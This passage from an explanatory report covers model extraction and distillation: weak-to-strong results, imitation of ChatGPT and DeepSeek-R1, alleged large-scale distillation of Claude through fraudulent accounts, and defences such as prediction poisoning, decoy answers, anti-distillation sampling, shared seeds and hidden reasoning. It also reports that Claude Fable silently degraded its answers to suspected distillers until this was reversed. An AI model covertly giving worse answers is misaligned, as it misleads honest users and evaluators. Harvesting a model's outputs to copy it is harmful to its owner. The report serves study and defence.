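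Most later theory also gives the surrogate some advantage. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three: greater capacity, stronger or different regularisation, and early stopping. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a simple image network that learned from a weaker one. With abundant data, the stronger network corrected wrong labels early in training, but its performance could fall if training continued. With scarce data, it could memorise the wrong labels and do either well or badly on new inputs, depending on how many examples it had. The bounds in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also favour an accurate, well-calibrated victim and a surrogate that doesn't train for too long.

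Other results describe failures. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies misleading cues, such as a type of scanner that happens to be common among sick patients. If exceptions to the cue are equally common in the victim's labelled data and the surrogate's unlabelled data, the surrogate beats the victim once it has enough pseudo-labels. If their frequencies differ, it may not, even with unlimited pseudo-labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a model fine-tuned on weak labels doesn't converge on the truth as data accumulate.

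Researchers have found it easier to reproduce a copy's gain over the original model than its parity with a model trained on true labels. *Trust Functions* (2026), which proposes a way to choose which weak labels to trust, cites three studies from 2023 to 2025 in which copies trained on weak labels remained less accurate than models trained on true labels.

### When a teacher is better than real data

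*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary training with distillation for language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. These models predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. In ordinary training, the label is the token that actually comes next in the text, while in distillation it is the teacher's full set of probabilities for the next token. The researchers measured each model's cross-entropy on real text, where lower is better.

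The teacher's probabilities can be more informative than real text, because a sentence can often continue in several ways and the text shows only one. Distillation from a suitable teacher therefore produced a better student than ordinary training when the amount of data was modest, but ordinary training always matched or beat distillation once there was enough data. Larger students needed more data to reach that point.

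Distillation can save computation if a teacher already exists or will have other uses. Training a teacher just to produce one student takes more computation than training the student directly.

Some students outperformed teachers smaller than themselves, which repeats the weak-to-strong result in a different setting. This happened only with limited data. As the student was trained on more of the teacher's outputs, its cross-entropy fell below the teacher's and then rose back towards it. With enough examples, a large enough student also copies its teacher's mistakes.

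Busbridge and colleagues fitted a formula to their results. In simplified form, it is

L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's cross-entropies, N is the student's parameter count, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. The other letters are positive constants, except g, which grows as the teacher improves. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through L_T. The formula predicts cross-entropy to within about 1%, but its second term is always positive, so it can't describe the students that beat their teachers.

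Beyer and colleagues found earlier that distilling image classifiers works best when training runs for a very long time. Busbridge and colleagues aren't sure why their results differ, but they point out that the image models saw the same pictures many times, while their own students rarely saw the same text twice.

### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

In the formula, improving the teacher lowers the first term but raises the second. Beyond some point, the second term rises more than the first falls, so the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap, though the teacher's size isn't the only cause. In a small experiment by Busbridge and colleagues, giving a large teacher more training data also eventually made a smaller student worse.

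They explain it with a simplified model, in which the truth is a sum of components and a budget limits how large a model's coefficients can be. Suppose the truth has three components, each with a coefficient of 2, and the squares of a model's coefficients can add up to at most 4. The student can learn only the first component.

| Components the teacher can learn | Teacher's coefficients | Teacher's error | Student's coefficient | Student's error |
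|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 1.41, 1.41 | 2.16 | 1.41 | 2.89 |
| 3 | 1.15, 1.15, 1.15 | 1.46 | 1.15 | 2.95 |

The error is the square root of the sum of squared differences from the true coefficients. The better teacher spreads its budget over components that the student can't learn, and is less accurate on the one component the student can learn.

The evidence from model extraction is weaker. Chen and colleagues copied six Trustpilot victim models with the same small BERT. A more accurate victim usually produced a slightly better copy, although they concluded that it didn't help. The least accurate victim, at 85.53%, produced the worst copy, at 85.15%. The most accurate, at 87.21%, produced the second-best copy, at 85.99%, which was 0.14 points behind the best. The copies' accuracy generally improved by less than the victims' did.

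### When to expect a loss, parity or a gain

Whether the copy matches or beats the original depends mainly on what the copy has that the original lacked. The last column of the table compares the copy with the reference model.

| Situation | Compared with the victim | Compared with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Few inputs, or inputs unlike the real task | Loss, sometimes very large | Often unknown; little difference if the victim labels the inputs correctly |
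| New inputs from the victim's own distribution, same amount of data and same pretrained model | Near parity | Near parity if the victim is accurate |
| Inputs from a new domain where the victim is mediocre | Often a gain | Often a large loss |
| Several victims of similar quality with different errors | Usually a gain | Loss on most tasks, occasionally parity |
| A much stronger pretrained surrogate | Usually a gain, smaller if it learns the victim's errors | Usually a loss |
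| Unlimited pseudo-labels from one victim, and a surrogate able to copy it exactly | Parity | Loss wherever the victim is wrong |
| Pseudo-labels plus some true labels | Gain possible | Depends on how many labels are true |

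## Is the loss the same for large language models?

Large language models also tend to lose accuracy when they learn from another model's answers, but the size of the loss varies. One small model trained on answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 is 13 points less accurate than R1 on one maths test and 51 points less accurate on a harder one. Wrong labels can do little harm. In one experiment, models learned almost as much from wrong solutions to maths problems as from right ones.

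### When the label is a long text

A classifier's label is one item from a fixed list. A language model's answer can run to thousands of tokens, and the student learns to predict each token from the question and the tokens before it:

L = −Σₜ log s(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the t-th token of the victim's answer, and s is the student's probability for that token. Every token is a hard label, because commercial services usually hide the victim's probabilities for the other possible tokens.

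Many questions have more than one good answer, so a copy can be right without matching the victim's text. Accuracy is easy to measure only when a question has a checkable result, such as a number or a program that passes its tests. Otherwise, people or other models have to judge the answers, and a confident style can mislead them.

When the victim is a reasoning model, the label can also include the long chain of thought it writes before answering. If the victim makes one arithmetic mistake near the end, its final answer is wrong, but most of the text is still a good example of how to solve the problem.

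A label penalty is also harder to define for a language model than for a classifier. Measuring it requires correct solutions to the same questions from another source, and human-written solutions differ from a model's in length and style as well as in correctness. Most studies therefore report only how far the student falls short of its teacher or how much it improves on its starting point.

### Copies of ChatGPT in 2023

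By early 2023, several groups had trained open chatbots on ChatGPT's answers and reported that they nearly matched it. The developers of one, Vicuna, claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested such claims by training copies of their own. They started from GPT-2 and LLaMA, open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, and used two collections of ChatGPT's answers:

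- a broad collection of up to 150 million tokens, mostly conversations that users had posted online
- a narrow collection of 6,000 short factual questions and answers, which ChatGPT wrote in imitation of a test called Natural Questions

They then asked 71 crowd workers to compare the broad copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without saying which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Scores on Natural Questions gave a very different picture:

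| Training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow collection | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | 31 |

Broad imitation made both models worse at factual questions. The larger copy scored 16 points below ChatGPT, while the same model trained on the narrow collection scored 4 points below, closing 64% of the original gap. The broad copies also did not improve on exam questions or programming tasks, even with more training data. Starting from a larger base model helped much more than adding data.

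The crowd workers missed this because the copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time and the copy 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. GPT-4 judged 98% of the copy's answers to have an authoritative tone, compared with 57% of the base model's. One copy answered a technical question about machine learning with a well-organised list that was completely inaccurate.

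Gudibande and colleagues argue that a language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that the imitation data, which is about a thousandth the size of the pretraining data, can't replace it. Training the student on facts it doesn't know may even teach it to guess. They conclude that closing the gap would take either a far larger imitation dataset or a better base model. They acknowledge that they tried only simple ways of collecting data, and that ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions during its own training, which would exaggerate the gap.

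### The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it mainly by reinforcement learning (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The model attempts problems with known answers, a program checks the results, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

DeepSeek also used R1 to train six smaller models from the open Qwen and Llama families. An intermediate version of R1 wrote about 600,000 worked solutions, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. The smaller models learned only by imitating these texts. The table compares four of them with R1 and the intermediate version.

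| Model | AIME 2024 (maths competition) | MATH-500 (easier maths problems) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Intermediate version | 74.0% | 95.9% | 70.7% | 63.5% |
| Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
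| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter student is 3 to 9 points less accurate than R1. It was trained on worked solutions written by an intermediate version of R1. It is less than 2 points behind that version on both maths tests, but 8.6 points behind on science and 6.3 on programming.

How the smallest student compares with GPT-4o, a much larger model that doesn't write out long reasoning, depends on the test. The student scores 28.9% on AIME, a maths test, against GPT-4o's 9.3%, but it scores 16 points lower than GPT-4o on both science and programming. Judging the student by maths alone would badly overestimate its overall ability.

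These results mostly fit the conditions that Gudibande and colleagues set, despite seeming to contradict the 2023 findings. The base models were better, and the training set was far larger, at about 4.3 billion tokens, or 29 times the broad ChatGPT collection. Three quarters of the examples were maths or programming, the subjects of most of the tests, so this was closer to narrow imitation than to broad. DeepSeek's comparison of the students also didn't include a test of factual recall like Natural Questions, on which the broad copies of ChatGPT did badly.

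### Imitation with checked answers

To train R1's student models, Guo and colleagues sampled several solutions from the teacher for each reasoning problem and kept only those that reached the known correct answer, a procedure called rejection sampling. The students were therefore trained on model-written text that had been filtered using ground truth.

This can make the labels more accurate than the teacher. If a teacher solves a problem with probability p, then k independent attempts include at least one correct solution with probability

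1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A teacher that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 76% chance of producing at least one correct solution in four attempts. The check removes the 70% of its solutions that are wrong, so every final answer in the training set is right, although the reasoning may still contain mistakes. A student trained this way can therefore avoid some of the teacher's errors, whereas training it only to copy the teacher does not discourage them.

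Reinforcement learning uses ground truth more directly, because the student learns from its own checked attempts instead of a teacher's text. Guo and colleagues applied it to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which reached 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA. The distilled student of the same size reached 72.6% and 62.1%. R1's solutions were evidently better training material than what the smaller model could find by itself. The training method and the data both differed, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the accuracy lost by using a model's labels. Developers can also combine the two methods, but the resulting model's score doesn't show how much imitation contributed.

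### Does it matter if the solutions are wrong?

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a training set for reasoning. In one, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 63,200 answers to maths questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on a random half of them averaged 41.6 over eight tests. It averaged 40.0 when that half was chosen from answers a GPT model had approved, and 41.9 when it was trained on all 63,200. The GPT model's approval was itself a kind of pseudo-label, so checking against true answers might still help. But the researchers found no significant benefit from their other filters either, and they left filtering out of their final method.

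That method produced OpenThinker3-7B, which was trained on 1.2 million examples written by QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, with no check on the answers. It averaged 55.3 over twelve tests, compared with 24.0 for the model it started from and 42.9 for DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter student. But on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, its score fell from 12.7% to 10.2%.

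The size of OpenThinker3-7B's lead over DeepSeek's student depends on whose measurement of the student one uses. Guha and colleagues measured the student at 33.2% on GPQA, while DeepSeek reported 49.1%. OpenThinker3-7B scored 53.7%, so its lead is either 20.5 points or 4.6. Differences in test procedure can therefore be larger than many of the losses in this report.

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested wrong solutions more directly. A small Qwen3 model made 16 attempts at each of 3,000 maths problems, producing 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 incorrect ones. They trained some students only on the correct solutions and others only on the incorrect ones. On five maths tests, the students trained on incorrect solutions were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on correct ones, and improved 94.7% as much over the base models. With the standard training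 loss, the two groups' scores on general knowledge, science and programming differed by at most 1.6 points on average for each of the four student models.

These students didn't memorise the wrong answers. One 4-billion-parameter model solved 13.1% of the training problems before training, 34.6% after training on incorrect solutions, and 36.4% after training on correct ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that students mainly learn how to reason step by step, using knowledge they already have. They also trained larger models only on problems the models could already solve, and the models' scores on other tests still improved.

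This looks very different from the results for the classifiers that copied their teachers' systematic errors. One probable reason is that most steps in a long solution are sound, and the wrong answer makes up only a few of its tokens. Another is that 16 attempts at one problem can go wrong in different ways, so the student may have no single mistake to learn. Neither reason would apply to a short factual answer that the teacher always gets wrong.

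The comparison isn't perfectly controlled either. There were 16% more incorrect solutions than correct ones, and they came disproportionately from hard problems, which may be more useful for training. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared 1,000 unfiltered solutions with the 421 that had correct answers, and similarly found that filtering had disproportionately removed long attempts at difficult problems. It too concludes that wrong solutions can teach a model to reason.

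Stricter checking can also lower accuracy by leaving too few examples. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) checked a teacher's reasoning by hand on questions about dates. Students trained on solutions with correct final answers did 5% to 11% better than students trained only on solutions whose reasoning had also passed the human check. The paper attributes this to a trade-off between the quality and quantity of examples.

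### Does a better teacher produce a better student?

A stronger teacher often doesn't produce a better student. In experiments by Guha and colleagues, students of QwQ-32B did better than students of DeepSeek-R1, although R1 is the stronger model on several tests. When the training data was maths questions, the QwQ-32B student scored 71.6% on maths, compared with 64.8% for the R1 student.

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of 11 teachers and 5 students. Each teacher solved the same 5,000 maths problems, and the researchers repeated the procedure three times. The table gives average scores on four maths tests for some of the pairs.

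| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3 student, 14 billion parameters | Qwen2.5 student, 7 billion | Qwen2.5 student, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 47.3 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 40.7 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 52.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 52.0 | 34.2 |
| Magistral-Small (24 billion) | 71.0 | 68.8 | 47.6 | 30.6 |

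No student in any of the 55 pairs matched its teacher. The smallest shortfall was 2.2 points, for the largest student of Magistral-Small, but only because that teacher is weak. When the same student learned from R1, it was 14 points behind its teacher but much more accurate than when it learned from Magistral-Small. Someone choosing a teacher should therefore compare the students' scores and ignore the shortfall.

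Yang and colleagues think that a good solution should be new to the student without being too foreign. For each token in a solution, they calculate its surprisal, −log of the student's probability for it, and its rank among all the tokens the student might have written next. Their measure is

RSR = (sum of the ranks) / (sum of the surprisals)

and lower is better. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.1 and ranks it second. The surprisal is 2.3 and the ratio is 0.87. A token with a probability of 0.001 and a rank of 50 has a ratio of 7.2, because it is too unlike anything the student would write. A token with a probability of 0.9 and a rank of 1 has a ratio of 9.5, because the student has almost nothing to learn from it. Across the teachers, the ordering by this measure matched the ordering of the students' results closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would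 be a perfect match).

Very small students have particular trouble with long or sophisticated solutions. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to 7,500 maths problems. They compared a teacher with 3 billion parameters with one of 72 billion, and separately compared short solutions with long ones. These are the average scores of some Qwen2.5 students on five maths tests:

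| Student's parameters | Small teacher | Large teacher | Short solutions | Long solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.4 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 33.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.7 | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| 7 billion | 42.3 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| 32 billion | 53.0 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 73.0 |

Long solutions clearly harmed the two smallest students, while the 32-billion-parameter student gained almost 14 points from them. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9 when trained on a mix of one long solution for every four short ones, which was better than with either kind alone. The evidence about the teacher's size is weaker. A single AIME problem changes these averages by about 0.7 points, so the difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter student could come from one or two questions.

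The capacity gap from the last section therefore also affects reasoning, but it needn't decide the choice of teacher. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) finds that, on tasks a small model can't already do well, the benefits of a stronger teacher can outweigh the gap, largely because a stronger teacher makes more training data available. It recommends first checking that distillation improves the student at all, then choosing the better teacher if the teachers differ substantially.

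### The allegations of 2026

Some companies may be distilling their competitors' commercial models on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
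|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replacements for politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It says DeepSeek used some prompts to have Claude write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would turn an ordinary answer into a reasoning example. It also says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate method that AI developers routinely use on their own models, but it objects to competitors copying its models in breach of its terms. Anthropic competes with the companies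 it accuses and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in how people interpret these figures.

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made broader accusations in a joint advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns", naming the same three companies as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of how they develop AI. The advisory also links particular models to particular sources. For example, it alleges that Moonshot AI used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3.

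The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of acquiring distilled data. That figure had made DeepSeek famous around the world (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but OpenAI and Anthropic released them in August and September 2025, months after the original R1. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed only to later versions.

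In their paper on R1, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek write that the company pretrained V3, the model underlying R1, on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. They say that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. This statement predates both sets of allegations and concerns only pretraining, so it doesn't settle whether DeepSeek collected other companies' answers for later stages of training.

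Even if every allegation is true, the number of queries isn't a measure of how accurate the resulting models became. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are few compared with the 800,000 examples it used to train R1's students, but Yu and colleagues obtained large gains from about 22,000 solutions. Many queries can also achieve little, as happened with the broad copies of ChatGPT.

Not all queries are necessarily training examples. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax also used Claude for its own software development. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, which uses Claude's judgement without copying its text. To find out how much the copied data contributed, a developer would have to retrain the same model without it and compare the two versions on the same tests.

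## How far can the owner of a model make the loss worse?

Researchers can test how much a victim's answers contribute to a surrogate's accuracy by deliberately making them worse and training the same surrogate on them. Owners can also do this to make a model harder to copy, but honest customers may get the worse answers too. Hiding a classifier's probabilities affects customers little, and usually lowers the surrogate's accuracy only slightly. Giving wrong answers to unfamiliar inputs can cancel most of what an attacker gains from such inputs, but it also lowers the victim's accuracy on real inputs. With language models, the defences that researchers have measured lower the student's scores on maths and programming tests by about 5 to 13 points.

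### Hiding the probabilities

Returning only the top class doesn't change a service's accuracy, but customers lose the probabilities. That matters if they use the probabilities to decide, for example, which scans a doctor should check.

Krishna and colleagues' surrogates lost less than a point when they were trained on only the victim's chosen labels. Shafran and colleagues found much larger losses for attackers with very few real inputs. Each attacker's 50,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 victim consisted of some of the victim's training photographs and many unrelated images.

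| Real photographs | Other queries | Accuracy with hard labels | Accuracy with soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Random noise | 26.43% | 47.24% |
| 500 | House numbers | 68.14% | 75.33% |
| 5,000 | Random noise | 81.31% | 82.56% |

Hiding the probabilities lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 20.8 points when it was trained with 500 real photographs and random noise, but by only 1.25 points with 5,000 real photographs. The defence therefore harms attackers most when their copies would have been poor anyway. Soft labels helped even less on the language task MNLI than on CIFAR-10.

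### Changing the probabilities

An owner can also return false probabilities. Random noise is a poor choice because a customer who asks a single question can't remove it, while a copy trained on many answers can average much of it out, as the copies of noisy models did in He and colleagues' experiments.

Prediction poisoning, which Orekondy and colleagues proposed in 2019, chooses the false probabilities deliberately. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, describe its aim as distorting the attacker's training signal as much as possible. With the cross-entropy loss, each training step pushes the surrogate's raw score for class k in proportion to tₖ − sₖ, the target minus the surrogate's own probability. The cat photograph from the first section shows how an altered answer can reverse the push:

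| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's probabilities | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Victim's honest answer | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Push from the honest answer | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Poisoned answer (invented) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Push from the poisoned answer | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

Both answers rank cat first, so a customer who only wants the top class notices no difference. But training on the poisoned answer lowers the surrogate's score for cat and raises its score for fox. Customers who rely on the probabilities are worse off than if the service had returned none, because they now believe there is a 40% chance of a fox. The owner also can't see the surrogate and has to guess which false answer would do the most damage.

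In a 2021 method by Ma and colleagues, the owner fine-tunes the victim to spread its remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes. This removes the information about which other classes an input resembles.

### Wrong answers to unfamiliar inputs

Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed in 2020 that a service should answer familiar inputs correctly and unfamiliar ones incorrectly. Shafran and colleagues built a similar system. They don't present it as a defence, but as a way to test how much surrogates learn from unfamiliar inputs. For CIFAR-10, it works like this:

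1. The victim classifies the query. If its confidence is above a threshold, the service returns the real answer.
2. If not, a decoy model takes over. It compares the query with 50 reference points, five for each class, and finds the nearest one.
3. The decoy replaces that point's class with a different one, following a fixed scheme, and returns made-up scores that are typical of the new class.

The replacement is necessary because the victim also has low confidence on some real photographs. Without it, the decoy would often classify these correctly and give the attacker useful labels. The fixed scheme makes the false labels consistent enough for a surrogate to learn. In one test, the surrogate agreed with the decoy more often than the 10% expected by chance, so it had used some of its capacity to learn the false labels.

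Shafran and colleagues illustrate the attacker's extra work with a victim model that divides a plane along a straight line. An attacker needs two queries to find the line. If the owner adds one false boundary on each side of the real region, the attacker needs at least six queries. Two false boundaries on each side raise the minimum to ten.

This defence also harms honest users whenever the victim's confidence on a real photograph is low. The table shows how often that happens at two softmax temperatures. A higher temperature lowers the victim's confidence on every input, so more queries go to the decoy.

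| Confidence threshold | Real photographs sent to the decoy, T = 1 | Victim's accuracy, T = 1 | Real photographs sent to the decoy, T = 2 | Victim's accuracy, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95.5% | 0% | 95.5% |
| 75% | 2.5% | 94.5% | 7.4% | 91.4% |
| 90% | 4.7% | 93.2% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 95% | 6.5% | 92.0% | 40.5% | 60.4% |
| 99% | 10.6% | 88.9% | 99.7% | 2.3% |

At temperature 1, a threshold of 95% lowers the victim's accuracy from 95.5% to 92.0%. The decoy answers 6.5% of real photographs but accuracy falls by 3.5 points, so the victim would have got roughly half of those photographs wrong. The error rate still rises from 4.5% to 8.0%, which many customers would notice. On MNLI, the same setting lowers accuracy from 83.6% to 81.5%.

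The mild setting lets too many strange queries through. At temperature 1, the CIFAR-10 victim is so confident about random images that most of them would get real answers with a threshold of 90%. At temperature 2, almost none would. Shafran and colleagues therefore used temperature 2 in their main tests on surrogates, but at that temperature a threshold of 95% lowers the victim's accuracy to 60.4%. They found that the decoy reduced the attacker's benefit less at temperature 1.

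The decoy hurt attackers with little real data the most, because they depended most on unrelated queries. Without the decoy, those queries can improve the accuracy of a surrogate with 1% of the training photographs by up to 50%. With it, the surrogate's accuracy fell close to that of a surrogate trained on the real photographs alone, and sometimes below it.

This is unusually clean evidence about labels, because the queries and the training method stayed the same and only the answers changed. A meaningless image has no true label, but the victim's real answer to it still helped the surrogate, since replacing that answer lowered accuracy.

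In another test, the attackers sent ImageNet photographs to victims that classify indoor scenes, bird species and everyday objects. Attackers who already had plenty of real data got worse copies than if they had sent no extra photographs. The decoy had less effect on MNLI attacks that used Wikipedia sentences or strings of real words. These queries share many common words with the real task, so the victim's predictions had high confidence and the decoy rarely replaced them.

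No version of this defence can do much against an attacker who has many inputs from the real task. Shafran and colleagues point out that the owner would have to give wrong answers to those inputs too, and honest customers send the same kind of inputs.

### Steering a language model's choice of words

A language model chooses each token at random according to its probabilities, and the owner can also change those probabilities. Anti-distillation sampling, a 2025 method by Savani and colleagues, shifts them toward tokens that would increase a student's loss on some later task. Suppose a model could continue a solution with "so" (probability 0.5), "thus" (0.3) or something else (0.2). If training on "thus" would do more harm to a student's maths, the model would choose "thus" more than 30% of the time. Over thousands of tokens, these choices could produce text that still reads well but is less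 useful for training a student.

This also affects the teacher's answers, which no longer come from the distribution its developer trained it to produce. Diao and colleagues object that the resulting bias can lower the quality of the answers honest users get. A stronger shift harms the student more but also moves the answers further from the ones the teacher would normally give.

An owner can limit the harm to honest users by degrading only the answers to suspicious requests, but honest requests can look suspicious too. According to AI Brief's *Anthropic reverses Claude Fable's invisible anti-distillation guardrail* (2026), Anthropic silently degraded Claude Fable 5's answers when its system suspected distillation. Researchers and competitors objected that this could corrupt evaluations and legitimate development work. Anthropic apologised and said it would instead send such requests to an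 older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and make the switch visible. It is hard to say how much accuracy a distiller's student would lose from this switch, since a weaker teacher doesn't always produce a worse student.

### Repeating the same answers across accounts

Diao and colleagues call their own method "lossless" because it leaves each answer's probabilities unchanged. It is aimed at distillers who spread their queries over many accounts. A model's random choices come from a number called a seed, and the same seed with the same question gives the same answer. Normally, every request gets a fresh seed. Under the new method, the service chooses it as follows:

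1. It sorts each question into a bucket with others of similar meaning.
2. It counts how many questions from this account have fallen into that bucket.
3. It calculates the seed from the bucket and the count, using a secret key.

A user with one account never gets the same seed twice, so the answers are as good and as varied as before. But if a distiller controls 50 accounts and uses the third question on each to ask about the same equation, all 50 answers are identical, so the distiller gets only one distinct training example.

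Diao and colleagues analyse how far a student's loss on new examples can exceed its loss on the training data. With K accounts that each send T queries, the usual bound on this gap shrinks as 1/√(KT). In the simplest version of their method, where the model generates without any question, the bound shrinks only as 1/√T. With 50 accounts and 20,000 queries each, that makes it about 7 times as large (√50), because the million answers include only 20,000 different ones. When users ask questions, N, the number of buckets the task's questions fall into, replaces K, and the bound has extra terms that depend on how much the questions within a bucket differ. The defence should therefore work best against someone who targets a single skill, because N is then small.

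They tested exactly this number of accounts and queries with an image generator, and measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better images. A student trained on ordinary answers scored 8.50. With full repetition across accounts, the student scored 29.8, while a user with one account still got images that scored 2.06. The student's training loss fell from 0.301 to 0.130, but its loss on new images rose from 0.340 to 0.848, so it had memorised a small set of pictures. A weaker setting, with only partly shared randomness and some queries in the wrong bucket, raised the student's FID only to 9.20.

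The teacher for the language models was Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters. It answered ten wordings of each question. In the defended version, questions in the same bucket shared a seed with probability 0.7, to imitate imperfect sorting.

| Test | Student | Before training | Ordinary answers | Defended answers | Loss from the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 43.59% | 73.39% | 62.72% | 10.7 points |
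| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math, 7 billion | 23.70% | 73.16% | 60.13% | 13.0 points |
| MATH (harder maths) | Llama, 8 billion | 13.54% | 28.18% | 22.47% | 5.7 points |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math, 7 billion | 6.20% | 32.66% | 27.57% | 5.1 points |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 56.70% | 71.95% | 65.20% | 6.8 points |

The students kept between 56% and 81% of their improvement, so the defence weakened the distillation but didn't prevent it. The paper's text reports larger losses on GSM8K (18.6 and 14.4 points) than the accuracies in its table show. The loss on HumanEval is only about 11 of 164 problems, but accuracy fell in all five rows.

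These losses occurred because the student had fewer independent answers, even though each answer was as likely to be right as before. The number of pseudo-labels can be misleading, because a student learns much less from a thousand near-copies of one solution than from a thousand separate attempts.

The method would give less varied answers to researchers who run large evaluations through many accounts, so Diao and colleagues recommend giving these researchers separate access.

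### Hiding the reasoning

The owner of a reasoning model can hide the chain of thought or show only a summary, much as the owner of a classifier can hide its probabilities. Hiding the reasoning hurts the student more than hiding probabilities does, because the student would learn mostly from the reasoning.

In October 2026, Anthropic published a comparison between a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning and one trained on summarised reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that the first solved 80.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, and the second solved 71.8%, which is 43 fewer tasks. If we treat the tasks as a random sample, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, so the choice of tasks alone probably doesn't explain the 8.6-point gap. Differences between training runs could add to that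 margin.

The 8.6 points don't measure how far the student falls short of its teacher, or how much accuracy is lost by training on another model's labels. Calculating the shortfall would require Opus 4.8's own score on the same test, and calculating how much the student learned from the summaries would require its score before training. 许 gives neither score. The student learned almost nothing from the summaries if it started at 70%, but most of what it would have learned from the full reasoning if it started at 40%.

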